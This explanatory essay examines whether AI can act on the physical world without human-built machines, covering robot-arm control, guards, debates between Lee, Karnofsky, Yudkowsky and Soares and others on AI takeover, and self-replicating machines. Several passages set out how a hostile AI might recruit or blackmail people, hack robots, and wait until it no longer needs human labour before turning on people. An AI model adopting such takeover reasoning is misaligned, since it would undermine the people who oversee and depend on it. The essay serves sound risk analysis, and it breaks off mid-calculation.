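# Can AI act on the physical world without machines that people built?

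## What it means for a program to act on the physical world

A computer program is a list of instructions for a processor, and running it changes little beyond the voltages inside the computer. To lift a cup or heat a flask, the program needs a device that turns its signals into movement or heat, or a person willing to follow instructions on a screen. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs, so they need the same help. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how reassuring this is. Some argue that people control what AI can do because they design, build and repair every robot and 3D printer. Others reply that the machines already exist and that it hardly matters who built them.

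### From a line of text to a closing gripper

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gave several language models tasks such as "put the plate on the stove", using a robot arm in a kitchen. A language model is a neural network trained mainly on text, and now often on images, that produces text, code or commands. The arm was a simulated Franka Panda, which has seven joints and a gripper for a hand. The manufacturer, Franka Robotics, publishes what the real arm does with a command, so we can trace a command to the movement of its joints.

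The model first produces seven numbers. On arms like this one, three usually set how far the hand should move, three set how it should turn, and one opens or closes the gripper. (The arm also has seven joints, but that is a coincidence.) Adding the movement and rotation to the hand's current position and angle gives its target position and angle.

A real arm could not use that target directly. Its control computer needs a new motion command every millisecond, and Franka Robotics notes that 20 milliseconds without one triggers an error. The models that Berman and colleagues tested usually took 5 to 15 seconds for a turn with one or two images, even without extended reasoning. So another program between the model and the arm has to divide the path to the target into thousands of small steps.

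For each step, the control computer calculates which joint angles would put the hand in the right place, a calculation called inverse kinematics. Six numbers fix the hand's position and orientation, but the arm has seven joints, so many sets of angles would work, and the software must select one. It may also alter the requested position slightly to keep the arm out of singularities, which are poses where the hand cannot move in some direction however the joints turn. A controller then compares the target angles with the measured ones and computes a torque, or turning force, for each joint.

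Torque comes from electric current. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, written for the physics simulator that Berman and colleagues used, gives the two basic equations:

- τ = K·i
- v = i·R + K·ω

Here τ is the torque, i the current through the motor's windings, K a constant of the motor, v the voltage across the motor, R the resistance of the windings and ω the speed of rotation. The K·ω term is the voltage a spinning motor generates, which opposes the supply, so a given voltage produces less torque the faster the motor turns.

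An amplifier sets the motor's voltage by switching the supply fully on and off, usually 2,000 to 20,000 times a second. Asada's *Introduction to Robotics*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a 10-volt supply that is on for 60% of each cycle and so delivers 6 volts on average. Gears then reduce the speed and increase the torque. With a ratio of 100, the top of the range Asada gives for robots, the joint turns a hundred times more slowly than the motor and, ignoring friction, with a hundred times the torque. The hand comes down over the plate, the gripper closes, and the hand lifts the plate off the counter.

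The program also receives information from the machine. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the arm reports the position, speed and torque of its joints a thousand times a second, along with estimates of any outside force on it. In the simulated kitchen, the model received camera images and force readings from the gripper after every movement. It never received the plate's coordinates, so it had to find the plate in the images.

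An actuator, such as a motor, valve or heater, turns a signal into a physical change. A sensor turns a physical state into a signal. The interface is the set of commands and readings through which a program can use a device, including the limits built into it. Franka's interface accepts five kinds of motion command for the arm: joint torques, joint positions, joint velocities, hand poses and hand velocities. Even joint torque commands, the lowest-level of the five, pass through the arm's own software. If a program commands zero torque at every joint, the arm stays up because that software adds the torque needed to cancel gravity.

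An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A model counts as an agent if it moves the hand, processes the new image and corrects itself, rather than writing out one plan for the plate and stopping.

The share of the chain that the model handles itself can vary widely. Under direct control, it chooses each movement, specifying either motor forces or, as with the plate, target positions for the gripper. Under programmatic control, it first writes a program, which then drives the machine. The model can also hand the hard part to a pretrained policy, a separate network trained in advance to turn simple commands such as "walk forward" into coordinated joint movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a pretrained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. In some of the kitchen tests,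 a VLA proposed each motion and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. Berman and colleagues found that a model's performance depended heavily on which of these arrangements it had.

### Limits built into the machine

A guard is software between model and machine that changes or rejects commands outside set limits. The Franka arm comes with both kinds. A rate limiter, on by default, smooths commands that would make the arm speed up or change direction too abruptly. The control computer then checks every command against fixed bounds and stops the motion at once if a command violates them. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives the hand's top speed as 1.7 metres per second for the Panda, officially the Franka Emika Robot, and 3.0 for the newer Research 3. Each joint also has a permitted range of angles, and its permitted speed falls as it nears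 the end of that range.

Whoever writes the program can disable the rate limiter, which is an optional setting in the same line of code that starts the motion. The program can also change the force at which the arm treats contact as a collision. After most errors, a single command clears the fault and lets the program continue without human involvement. The fixed bounds offer stronger protection because the arm's own computer applies them regardless of what the calling program has disabled. Franka Robotics offers its collision monitoring to help researchers during development, and says that it meets no safety standard and doesn't guarantee anyone's safety.

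All these limits concern angles, speeds and forces, so they would be the same for a plate and a knife of equal weight. Berman and colleagues call for a way to give a model physical access to certain objects while blocking it from others. This would be much harder to program than a speed limit, because the software would first have to recognise what the gripper is holding.

### Effects without control

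Some of the energy that goes into the arm's motors becomes unintended heat in the windings, at a rate of i²·R, instead of movement. The processor that runs the language model gives off heat in the same way, as does every other computer.

Physics sets a minimum for part of this heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

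Esposito's *Landauer Principle Stands up to Quantum Test* (2018) derives the figure from the second law of thermodynamics. When a system exchanges heat with its surroundings, the second law requires that ΔS + Q/T be at least zero, where ΔS is the change in the system's entropy and Q is the heat it releases. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and erasing it leaves a bit that is certainly 0, which has no entropy. ΔS is therefore −k ln 2, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

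The prediction went untested for half a century. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012) describes an experiment that used a single microscopic particle, which could sit in either of two energy wells, as a one-bit memory. The more slowly the experimenters erased the bit, the closer the average heat came to Landauer's minimum. Esposito reports that a team led by Mang Feng later confirmed the result with one trapped calcium ion, extending it to a fully quantum system.

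Landauer's bound applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that never discarded a bit could in theory avoid it. Ordinary processors discard bits all the time, and they lose far more energy to electrical resistance than the bound requires. A trillion erasures a second at Landauer's minimum would give off about three billionths of a watt. The world's data centres, which run AI models and most online services, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That averages about 55 gigawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's later *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects consumption doubling to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario.

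Every running program changes matter, and AI programs together change a good deal of it. But it would be odd to call this acting on the world, because a server gives off the same kind of heat whether the model is writing a sonnet or planning a route for a robot arm, and nothing directs that heat towards any result.

A program controls an effect when its output is directed at some state of the world and the effect varies with that output in the appropriate way. If the model had put other numbers in its command, the hand would have gone somewhere else. Control in this sense requires very little in the way of a mind. A thermostat qualifies because it has a target temperature and corrects towards it.

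The same device can produce controlled or uncontrolled effects, depending on how a program uses it. Suppose a program ran pointless calculations to warm a room to 20 degrees, checking a thermometer as it went. Its processor would be working as a heater, and the heat would be a controlled effect. Controlled movements can also have unintended effects, as when a robot arm reaching for a plate knocks a glass off the counter. Uncontrolled effects can cause problems on a large scale. The International Energy Agency notes that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators are installing batteries.

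### Three questions that pass for one

AI needs a physical interface to act on the world, almost by definition. However intelligent the AI is, a controlled effect outside the computer requires something that turns signals into physical change. The interface need not be a robot. Rus (2025), who leads a robotics research group at MIT, observed in *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence* that AI models had so far stayed largely in the digital world. Rus expected a new generation of devices, including power grids and smart homes, to carry out instructions in the real one. A person who reads a message and acts on it can also serve as the interface.

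The definition of an actuator does not require that people designed or built it. People did design and build the Franka arm, and people work in the factories that make its motors and chips. Whether machines could design, manufacture and repair other machines without people is a question about engineering and economics, and the answer may change with time.

Franka's engineers fixed the speed of the robot's hand and the range of its joints without having the plate in mind. The researchers supplied the plate and the instruction, and the model generated the movements. All three shaped the outcome, and the dispute is over how much of it the engineers determined.

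People often infer that they decide what AI does because AI can do nothing without machines and people make the machines. This does not follow, since both premises would be just as true of a robot arm with no guards. The conclusion may be right in particular cases, where the interface is narrow or the guards are good, but it needs a separate argument.

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on the answers. If designers do determine what happens, careful design of machines could prevent the worst outcomes, whatever goals an AI system might have. If they don't, a system whose goals conflict with human ones could use any connected machine to cause harm. As long as only people can keep the power stations and chip factories running, an AI system that wiped out humanity would also cut off its own supplies, which gives it a reason to hold back until machines can do that work.

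The evidence on this question is uneven. Conceptual argument can establish whether one claim follows from another, and the theory of self-copying machines covers what is possible in principle. Controlled experiments measure what particular models can do with particular robots, often in simulation. Observing printers, robots and laboratories in daily use shows how much human work they still need. Recorded cases of software wrecking machinery, and of programs getting people to do things for them, prove that such events can happen but give little indication of how often. Forecasts of when AI could do without human labour rest on all of this evidence plus a good deal of judgement, so they deserve the least weight.

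## The argument that human-built interfaces decide what AI can do

People who aren't worried about AI because it has no body tend to give their reasons briefly. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post that sets out to answer them, contains a typical example. As long as nobody puts the AI into robot bodies, it has few ways to affect the real world, and it would hardly turn against the people who maintain its servers and power supply. The remark about servers concerns what an AI would have reason to do. The remark about bodies concerns what it could do, and in full it runs roughly like this:

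1. A program outputs only symbols.
2. Symbols change matter only through an interface.
3. People design every interface.
4. So AI has no direct physical agency.
5. So people determine the physical outcomes.
6. So AI alone poses no physical danger.

The first three are premises, and they are close to true. The conclusions get steadily worse.

### Symbols and whatever carries them out

Apart from waste heat, a program outputs only symbols. Fake Nous' *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* makes this point with a version of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. You sit in a room, turn one set of numbers into another and pass the results out through a slot. The numbers turn out to encode a chatbot's side of a conversation, but you understood none of it. The post concludes that the chatbot understands nothing either.

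That may be right, but if the slot led to the control computer of a robot arm, your numbers would move the arm exactly as they would if you knew what they meant. An order to bomb a city also consists entirely of symbols, and it can still get people killed.

The second premise is true by definition, but only because the definition of an interface includes people who follow instructions. Nobody designed those people, so the third premise is false as stated. If it is narrowed to machines, it is true of nearly all of them today.

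Even with machines, the people who design an interface don't decide what others will do with it. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus describes how Uber and Lyft drivers banded together to game the software that managed them and coordinate price surges, a use the companies hadn't planned.

A reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, suggested that an AI program could take over an Amazon warehouse and send almost any product anywhere. The workers would notice nothing odd, because they already take items off shelves and pack them as a machine directs. Lee replied that it was a good example, but that he had trouble seeing how anyone would get from there to taking over the world.

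### Acting through a tool

Whether AI lacks "direct" physical agency depends on what makes an action direct. The philosopher Arthur Danto called an action basic if the agent doesn't do it by doing something else. Someone who moves a stone does it by pushing against the stone, and she pushes by moving her arm. Normally she doesn't move her arm by doing something else, so only moving her arm is basic. Some action has to be basic, or she would need to finish an endless series of actions before she could do anything.

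Nonbasic actions, such as the woman's moving the stone, are still actions. Almost everything that people praise or blame one another for, such as signing a treaty or running over a cyclist, is nonbasic. If an AI system has any basic actions, they consist of producing outputs, and everything it does with a robot arm is nonbasic. The system is then a few more causal steps from the result than the woman was, but its actions are in the same category as hers.

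Human action also involves more intermediate steps than people notice. Apart from releasing hormones, a brain affects the world only by sending nerve signals to muscles. If the nerves stop working, the brain can't move the body. Yet nobody concludes from this that brains have no physical agency, or that muscles decide what people do.

Basic actions also don't form a fixed list. Raising your left arm is usually basic, but Jennifer Hornsby points out in *Action and Aberration* that you can also lift it with your right hand. Raising it then isn't basic, because you do it by doing something else. The line between direct and indirect action can therefore move within a single body, so it would be strange if it marked a deep difference between bodies and machines.

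Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a device, are a real example. Practical Ethics' *Mind-controlled limbs and redefining the self* describes Jan, a 52-year-old woman paralysed from the neck down. Surgeons had implanted two microelectrode arrays in her left motor cortex, and a computer interpreted the signals and moved a robotic hand. After some weeks of training, she could pick up cones, blocks and small balls and put them down elsewhere, and she also fed herself chocolate.

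Engineers had designed every part of the system between Jan's brain and the chocolate, but Jan was the one who fed herself.

Philosophers disagree about whether this was an action in the full sense. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) argues that present behaviour of this kind fails the conditions for intentional physical action. One leading theory, for example, defines physical actions as bodily movements with the right causal relation to a person's intentions, and the movement of a robotic hand fits that definition awkwardly. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue instead that we should on the whole treat such behaviour as conventional action, and that the law should widen its definition of action to cover it.

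A sceptic about AI could reply that Jan has intentions and a language model doesn't. This is a fair point about what kind of agent each is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes action in a fairly weak sense from the richer human kind, in which the agent weighs the options, adopts a goal and knowingly pursues it. AI systems may well act only in the weak sense. But the dispute matters mainly for responsibility. A program that steers a robotic hand towards a piece of chocolate, and corrects its course when it misses, moves the chocolate whether or not it has an intention.

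### What the designer fixes and what the controller picks

Even if AI can act only through machines that people built, it does not follow that people determine the outcomes. An interface fixes the range of actions a device can perform, and whatever controls the device selects from that range. The inventors of chess, for example, fixed how each piece moves, but they did not choose the moves in last year's world championship.

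A small example shows how much room a simple interface can leave. Imagine a gripper that can move one centimetre at a time in six directions: up, down, left, right, forward or back. The interface accepts nothing else. If a program makes 40 moves, the number of possible sequences is

6⁴⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³¹.

Checking all of these sequences at a billion a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ years, some 30,000 times the age of the universe. Whoever designed the gripper made every sequence possible but can't have examined more than a tiny fraction of them, and the program picks which one to run. The gripper is also very crude compared with the kitchen robot in the last section, which took seven numbers at every step.

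Designers can still rule out whole classes of sequences without examining every sequence. For example, a guard that rejects every downward move would eliminate more than 99.9% of them, leaving 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷.

The guard has removed nearly all the sequences, but the remaining number is still enormous. Bits are a better measure of how much the rule limits the program. Picking one sequence out of 6⁴⁰ takes about 103 bits of information, and picking one out of 5⁴⁰ takes about 93, so the guard has removed about a tenth of the program's freedom.

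A guard works better if it checks the points the gripper would reach. In 40 moves the gripper can reach only 88,641 points. A designer could check them all on an ordinary computer and mark those that lie inside the hot oven or too near someone's face. If the guard then tests each move before the motors carry it out, it blocks every sequence that passes through a marked point, and nobody has to list the sequences. The fixed bounds on real robot arms work in much the same way, but they limit speeds and joint angles instead of points on a grid.

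This works as long as the harm shows up in something the guard measures. A guard that only limits speed would treat a robot carrying a knife the same as one carrying a plate. For some dangers, the guard would also need a record of what the robot did earlier. Pouring water into acid can make it boil and spit, so chemistry students learn to pour the acid into the water instead. Whether a robot is pouring acid or water may depend on how it filled the beakers ten minutes earlier.

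The claim that people determine the outcomes is sometimes nearly true. If an interface offers one button that dispenses one drink, the program chooses only when to press it, and the designers have decided almost everything else. The claim gets weaker as an interface allows more actions, and people generally buy robots because they can do many different things.

### The mastermind with no hands

The better sceptics don't rest their case on who built the machines. Elkus's essay begins with a villain who is all intellect and too frail to perform any physical action without a mechanical aid or an accomplice. The villain represents the isolated AI in many takeover stories. It has to get its way by persuasion, bribery and blackmail, which Elkus thinks is much harder than the stories make it seem.

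Elkus borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe what disrupts plans. Information turns out to be wrong, equipment breaks and, above all, other people fail to do what the plan requires. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it with a small circle and relied on informants, spies and officers who reported whatever their superiors wanted to hear. An AI that worked through people would also depend on helpers with their own interests, and some of them would cheat it. Elkus adds that people who write about AI have worried at length that machines will misinterpret what humans want, but have hardly considered how people might frustrate an AI's plans.

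This is a good objection to any story in which a clever program organizes a flawless conspiracy in two weeks. But the example doesn't fully support Elkus's argument, because friction is much less of an obstacle to causing destruction through other people than to achieving a particular goal through them. Putin didn't get the quick victory he had planned for, but he still started the largest war in Europe since 1945.

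Friction also hinders designers. As The New Atlantis essay itself observes, we can't guarantee that even the mindless machines we design and operate will behave as we wish. This is a problem for the view that designers determine the outcomes. Elkus also grants that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

*Memetic Judo #2* gives a short reply, credited to the writer Karl von Wendt, to the argument that an AI can't change the world significantly without a body. By the same reasoning, a human dictator couldn't either, since he can't invade another country on his own. The comparison shows that an agent can do great harm without using its own body, but it leaves out how dictators get followers. A dictator usually takes over an existing army and police force, and people obey him partly because they expect everyone else to. An AI system would have to acquire similar forces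 and obedience, or do without them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI could act on the physical world without machines that people built. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI much more intelligent than people would kill us all. Its online supplement *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* argues that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. It can pay people, trick them, blackmail them or ask them for help, and crime bosses have run their empires from prison by similar means. It could also hack robots, or companies might put it in charge of them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it plausible that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory would be enough.

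The length of the list matters more than any single item on it, because showing that one channel is closed does little to answer the argument if ten others are open. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, and they say it did this without trying. In the terms of the last section, the crowd was an effect of the program but not one that the program controlled. The example shows that people will act on what a machine tells them, but it does not show that a machine could get them to carry out a long plan.

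Lee doubts that an AI would find it easy to persuade people. In a discussion with readers at Understanding AI, he argued that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and meet face to face, whereas an AI starts with no friends and can't meet anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by pointing out that when OpenAI switched off a version of ChatGPT that tended to flatter users, they demanded it back in large numbers. That program had gained something like friends without planning to.

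### Whether danger needs a will

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach the sixth step by a different argument. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that computers can't have a will. In an interview for *Why AI will never rule the world* (Dormehl, 2022), Smith concludes that machines therefore can't have an evil will, and that we have no more to fear from them than from a gun. He says guns are dangerous because of the people who use them, and if an AI system does harm, he blames the people who built and programmed it.

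Smith's underlying argument is that every AI system is mathematical and that we cannot model consciousness, will or intelligence mathematically, so no machine can reproduce them. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), Fjelland argues in more detail that engineers need a model of a system to simulate it, and that complete models of complex systems are impossible. Even an archaeon, one of the simplest living cells, involves more than 100,000 interacting biomolecules.

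But engineers built today's language models by training large networks on data and finding out afterwards what they could do, without first writing down equations for the human mind. In an interview published in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Landgrebe told Dormehl that he used to turn down customers who wanted chatbots, because he thought such systems couldn't be modelled properly and wouldn't work. This suggests that the lack of a complete model is a poor guide to what computers can't do, though it doesn't prove that a computer can have a will.

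Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the will, their conclusion also requires that only something with a will can be dangerous by itself, and Fjelland's paper contains a counterexample. In 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with the most modern automatic navigation equipment. About an hour out, the GPS antenna slipped out of position and the system began to give false readings. The crew trusted it for another thirty hours, even after an officer failed to see a buoy that the ship should have passed, and the ship ran onto a sandbar. People had designed every part of the equipment, but the grounding was not the result of anyone's will, good or evil.

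Fjelland accepts Landgrebe and Smith's case against general intelligence in machines but rejects their reassurance, partly because people who come to rely on a machine lose the skills they would need to overrule it. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Bengio is concerned about a system that acts in the world autonomously, with no human to check that its actions are acceptable. Like Fjelland, he describes the danger without mentioning a will.

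As the comparison with guns suggests, we should hold a company responsible if it connects a badly tested program to a crane. But who deserves the blame for an accident is a different question from what caused it, and the program, unlike a gun, chooses how the machine moves.

### Starting with nothing

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lee argues against worrying about AI takeover. He accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence before long and that nobody can reliably make such systems follow human values. He thinks the weakest part of the case for doom is the claim that these systems would gain great power over the physical world. His argument doesn't depend on whether AI has a will or a body.

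One of Lee's reasons is that living things, wars and elections are too complicated for anyone to predict by thought alone, however clever they are. Someone eventually has to run an experiment, which is slow and often goes wrong. When a reader objected that a good enough simulation could replace the experiment, he replied at Understanding AI that every simulation of a rocket simplifies, and that only a real launch shows whether the simplifications were harmless and whether every part from a supplier matches its specifications.

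The reader pointed out that engineers build skyscrapers to new designs without first learning from several collapses. An AI could still run tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people. This seems right for skyscrapers, because engineers can draw on a long record of earlier buildings, but it is less convincing for anything new that has no such record.

Lee's other reason is that a rogue AI would start with almost no resources, against governments and companies that already own nearly everything. In chess, a small advantage in skill can decide the game because both players start with equal pieces. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped to win the Second World War, but neither ended up running a country, because putting their ideas to use took resources that only governments had. People could also ask other AI systems for help against the rogue one.

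Holden Karnofsky had tried to meet this kind of objection in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He doesn't assume that AI is cleverer than people, only that it can do whatever a person could do while working remotely at a computer. His argument is about numbers. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has trained one can run a great many copies on the same machines:

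copies = computing power used in training ÷ computing power to run one copy for a year.

Karnofsky calculates that there would be several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The figure depends on the accuracy of two estimates. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be tens of millions, still as many as a large country's workforce.

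Karnofsky then asks us to imagine an equally large population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation with only an internet connection. He thinks we would worry about them, so we should worry about the AIs too. He admits that the AIs would have a harder time because people could unplug their servers. But he expects that the AIs could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, and build up military equipment from there.

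Lee found that last part the hardest to believe. In a comment at Understanding AI, he asked what an AI would do next if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. He argued that in most of the developed world a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. The people the AI hires will work out what they are making, and some of them will report it. On an uninhabited island, it would have to build a port and an airport first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

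These are good objections to an AI that starts from scratch, but Karnofsky expects by default that businesses will already have put huge numbers of AIs to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps including in control of robots and weapons. In that case, someone else would already have obtained the permits. Lee accepts that it is totally plausible we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us. His remedy is to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure.

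The two therefore disagree more about how many machines people will have handed over to AI than about what a hostile AI could do with a given set of them. Lee's confidence about the number depends on a choice people have not yet made, and his remedy would be unnecessary if human-built interfaces were safe simply because humans had built them.

### What the owner of an interface can do

One difference between a brain and an AI system does favour the sceptics. An AI system that uses a robot arm normally depends on the arm's owner, who can restrict the interface, monitor it or take it away, whereas nobody else owns the nerves between a person's brain and arm.

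A guard narrows it, with the strengths and weaknesses already described. Watching an AI is in one respect easier than watching human workers, because every command reaches the arm as numbers and the owner can keep a complete record. But a person or another program still has to notice in time that forty commands that look harmless individually would together cause harm.

Taking the interface away is the strongest of these powers. For a single robot arm, that means unplugging it, but it is harder if the system runs in many places at once. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) reports on an analysis by the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation, of how to respond to a "catastrophic loss of control". One of the three options in the analysis is a "hunter-killer" AI that would destroy the rogue system, which would be unnecessary if switching the computer off always worked.

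Owners also have reasons not to use these powers. A robot usually earns its owner less if it can do less or has to wait for a supervisor. One reader of Understanding AI predicted extreme economic pressure against any rule that stopped AI systems from spending money.

The owner's power lasts only as long as the AI can't get the same effect in some other way, which needn't involve building anything. If one company withdraws its robot arm, the AI might rent another elsewhere or pay a person to do the work by hand. One person's refusal achieves little if someone else agrees.

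People as a whole are in a stronger position, because no AI system could currently keep its own power stations and chip factories running without them. Even writers who take the danger seriously accept that this dependence matters. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would have to build a robotic infrastructure and would be most exposed to attack while building it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that bodies and infrastructure are the main bottleneck once AI in data centres matches human ability.

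However, an AI could need people without obeying them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee grants that an AI could in theory run a whole society by telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do all the work at a reasonable cost, though he doubts that people would accept it. While the AI still needed them, they could refuse its instructions by taking out the earpieces. To remove that risk, it would need machines that could do the people's work and also make and repair one another.

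## Self-copying machines and the parts they cannot make

Every machine in use today came out of a factory that people built, usually with tools that other people made. Whether machines have to depend on people in this way is partly a question of logic, and the mathematician John von Neumann answered that part in the late 1940s by working out how a machine could build a copy of itself.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes two arguments that seemed to rule out a self-copying machine. The first is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line. The second is that a machine would need a description of itself to work from. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description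 of the description, and so on without end.

### A description used twice

Von Neumann's machine has four components, which Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, labels as a constructor A, a copier B, a controller C and a stored description Φ. We can picture the description as a long tape. The machine copies itself like this:

1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which reads it as instructions and builds a second constructor, copier and controller from whatever parts are lying around.
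2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting any of it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and switches it on.

Φ(X) is the description of a machine X. A builds X from Φ(X), and B copies Φ(X). When X is A + B + C, the result is another A + B + C with its own copy of Φ(A + B + C).

The tape describes the constructor, copier and controller but not itself, which avoids the endless regress. The machine makes a second tape by copying the first, which requires no description, just as you can photocopy a recipe without knowing how to cook. The machine must follow the tape to build its offspring, and it must also copy the tape, because offspring without one would have no instructions and could build nothing further.

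The scheme also answers the argument about assembly lines. An assembly line makes one product, whereas von Neumann's constructor can build anything that a tape describes, as long as the right kinds of parts exist. A longer tape gives a more complicated product, which can be as complicated as the constructor itself. A change in the tape affects the new machine's body and passes to its descendants, so such machines could in principle evolve, though von Neumann left that largely unexplored.

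Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells. Lano matches the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins, and the description to DNA and RNA. He matches the copier to RNA polymerase, which copies stretches of DNA into RNA. (When a cell divides, another enzyme, DNA polymerase, copies the DNA that the daughter cells inherit.)

Von Neumann described his first version only informally. A machine with an arm moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. For a rigorous proof, he switched to an imaginary grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. Each square changed according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Lano has since simulated a more mechanical version, in which six kinds of small machine, made from five kinds of block, sort blocks, copy a tape and build what it describes.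 The simulation has no gravity, the blocks never rotate, and glued blocks never separate.

A self-copying machine is therefore logically possible. But in all these versions the machine is given its parts, which can be as elaborate as the designer likes. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that is complete except for one fuse. A second robot that pushes the fuse in has, in a sense, made a copy of itself.

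Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, offers a measure that separates the fuse trick from the real thing:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of its most complicated input part.

Complexity might mean the number of components, or the energy needed to produce them. The ratio is barely above one for the robot with the fuse, if the nearly finished robot counts as an input part. Chirikjian suggests the ratio might be in the millions for a bacterium, which starts from molecules, and in the tens or hundreds for the artificial replicators that people have built so far.

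### What closure measures

Closure is the share of a machine's own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply when it makes a copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out what full closure would require:

- **Parts:** if someone took the whole system apart, down to the last screw, the system could make every item on the floor.
- **Materials:** it can process matter in every way the job requires, such as turning ore into steel.
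- **Energy:** it can generate enough energy, in the right forms, to run all of this.
- **Information:** it can direct every step itself.

A fully closed system still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them without help. It also has to make enough of each part, fast enough. A factory that needs a thousand bearings a year but makes only ten isn't fully closed, even though it can make bearings.

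Adding a machine to make a missing part tends to create a need for other parts. If the factory lacks bearings, designers can add a machine that makes them, but the factory must then also make that machine's motor and cutting tool. The NASA team proposed repeating this process until nothing was missing. Freitas and Merkle compare the work to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains, where every correction changes the count.

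Freitas and Merkle point out that the factories of the United States, taken together, already produce more factories, so full closure is less fanciful than it may sound. They also mention Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. The national economy is the better example, because a plant can make every part of a car without making every part of itself, which was the original complaint about assembly lines.

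One objection to calling an economy self-replicating is that it includes people. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system counts as self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, whether people or computers control it. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us whether machines could manage alone. The American economy shows that closure of materials and energy is possible when millions of people provide the information and much of the physical labor.

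As their example for information, Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses, which copy themselves without anyone controlling them. But viruses spread on computers that people have built and plugged in. They show that a program can manage its own copying, which is a far smaller job than managing a steelworks.

### One gram in a tonne

Engineers who plan factories in space often state closure as a percentage of mass, because launching mass is expensive. Freitas and Merkle report that preliminary studies estimated 90 to 96% closure for particular kinds of space manufacturing. The remainder consists of "vitamin parts", named after vitamin C, which people can't make. A person needs less than a tenth of a gram of it a day but will eventually die without it.

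A figure for closure by mass can hide the same sort of dependence. Suppose a one-tonne machine makes all of itself except one gram of computer chips. Its closure by mass is 99.9999%. If the chips stop coming, it will produce no more working copies, just as a machine that imports half its weight would produce none without its imports.

Chips are on nearly every list of vitamin parts because the equipment that makes them is very heavy compared with the chips themselves. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine weighing several tons contains only a few ounces of chips, a ratio of about 35,000 to one. A self-copying factory that made its own chips would have to include all the chip-making equipment and reproduce it each time the factory copied itself.

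Importing them looks cheap by comparison, at least to begin with. A machine of mass M that makes a share c of its own mass needs imports of (1 − c) × M for each copy. If every machine makes one copy in each round, there are 2ⁿ machines after n rounds. One of these is the original, so the suppliers have to provide for 2ⁿ − 1 copies:

imports = (1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1).

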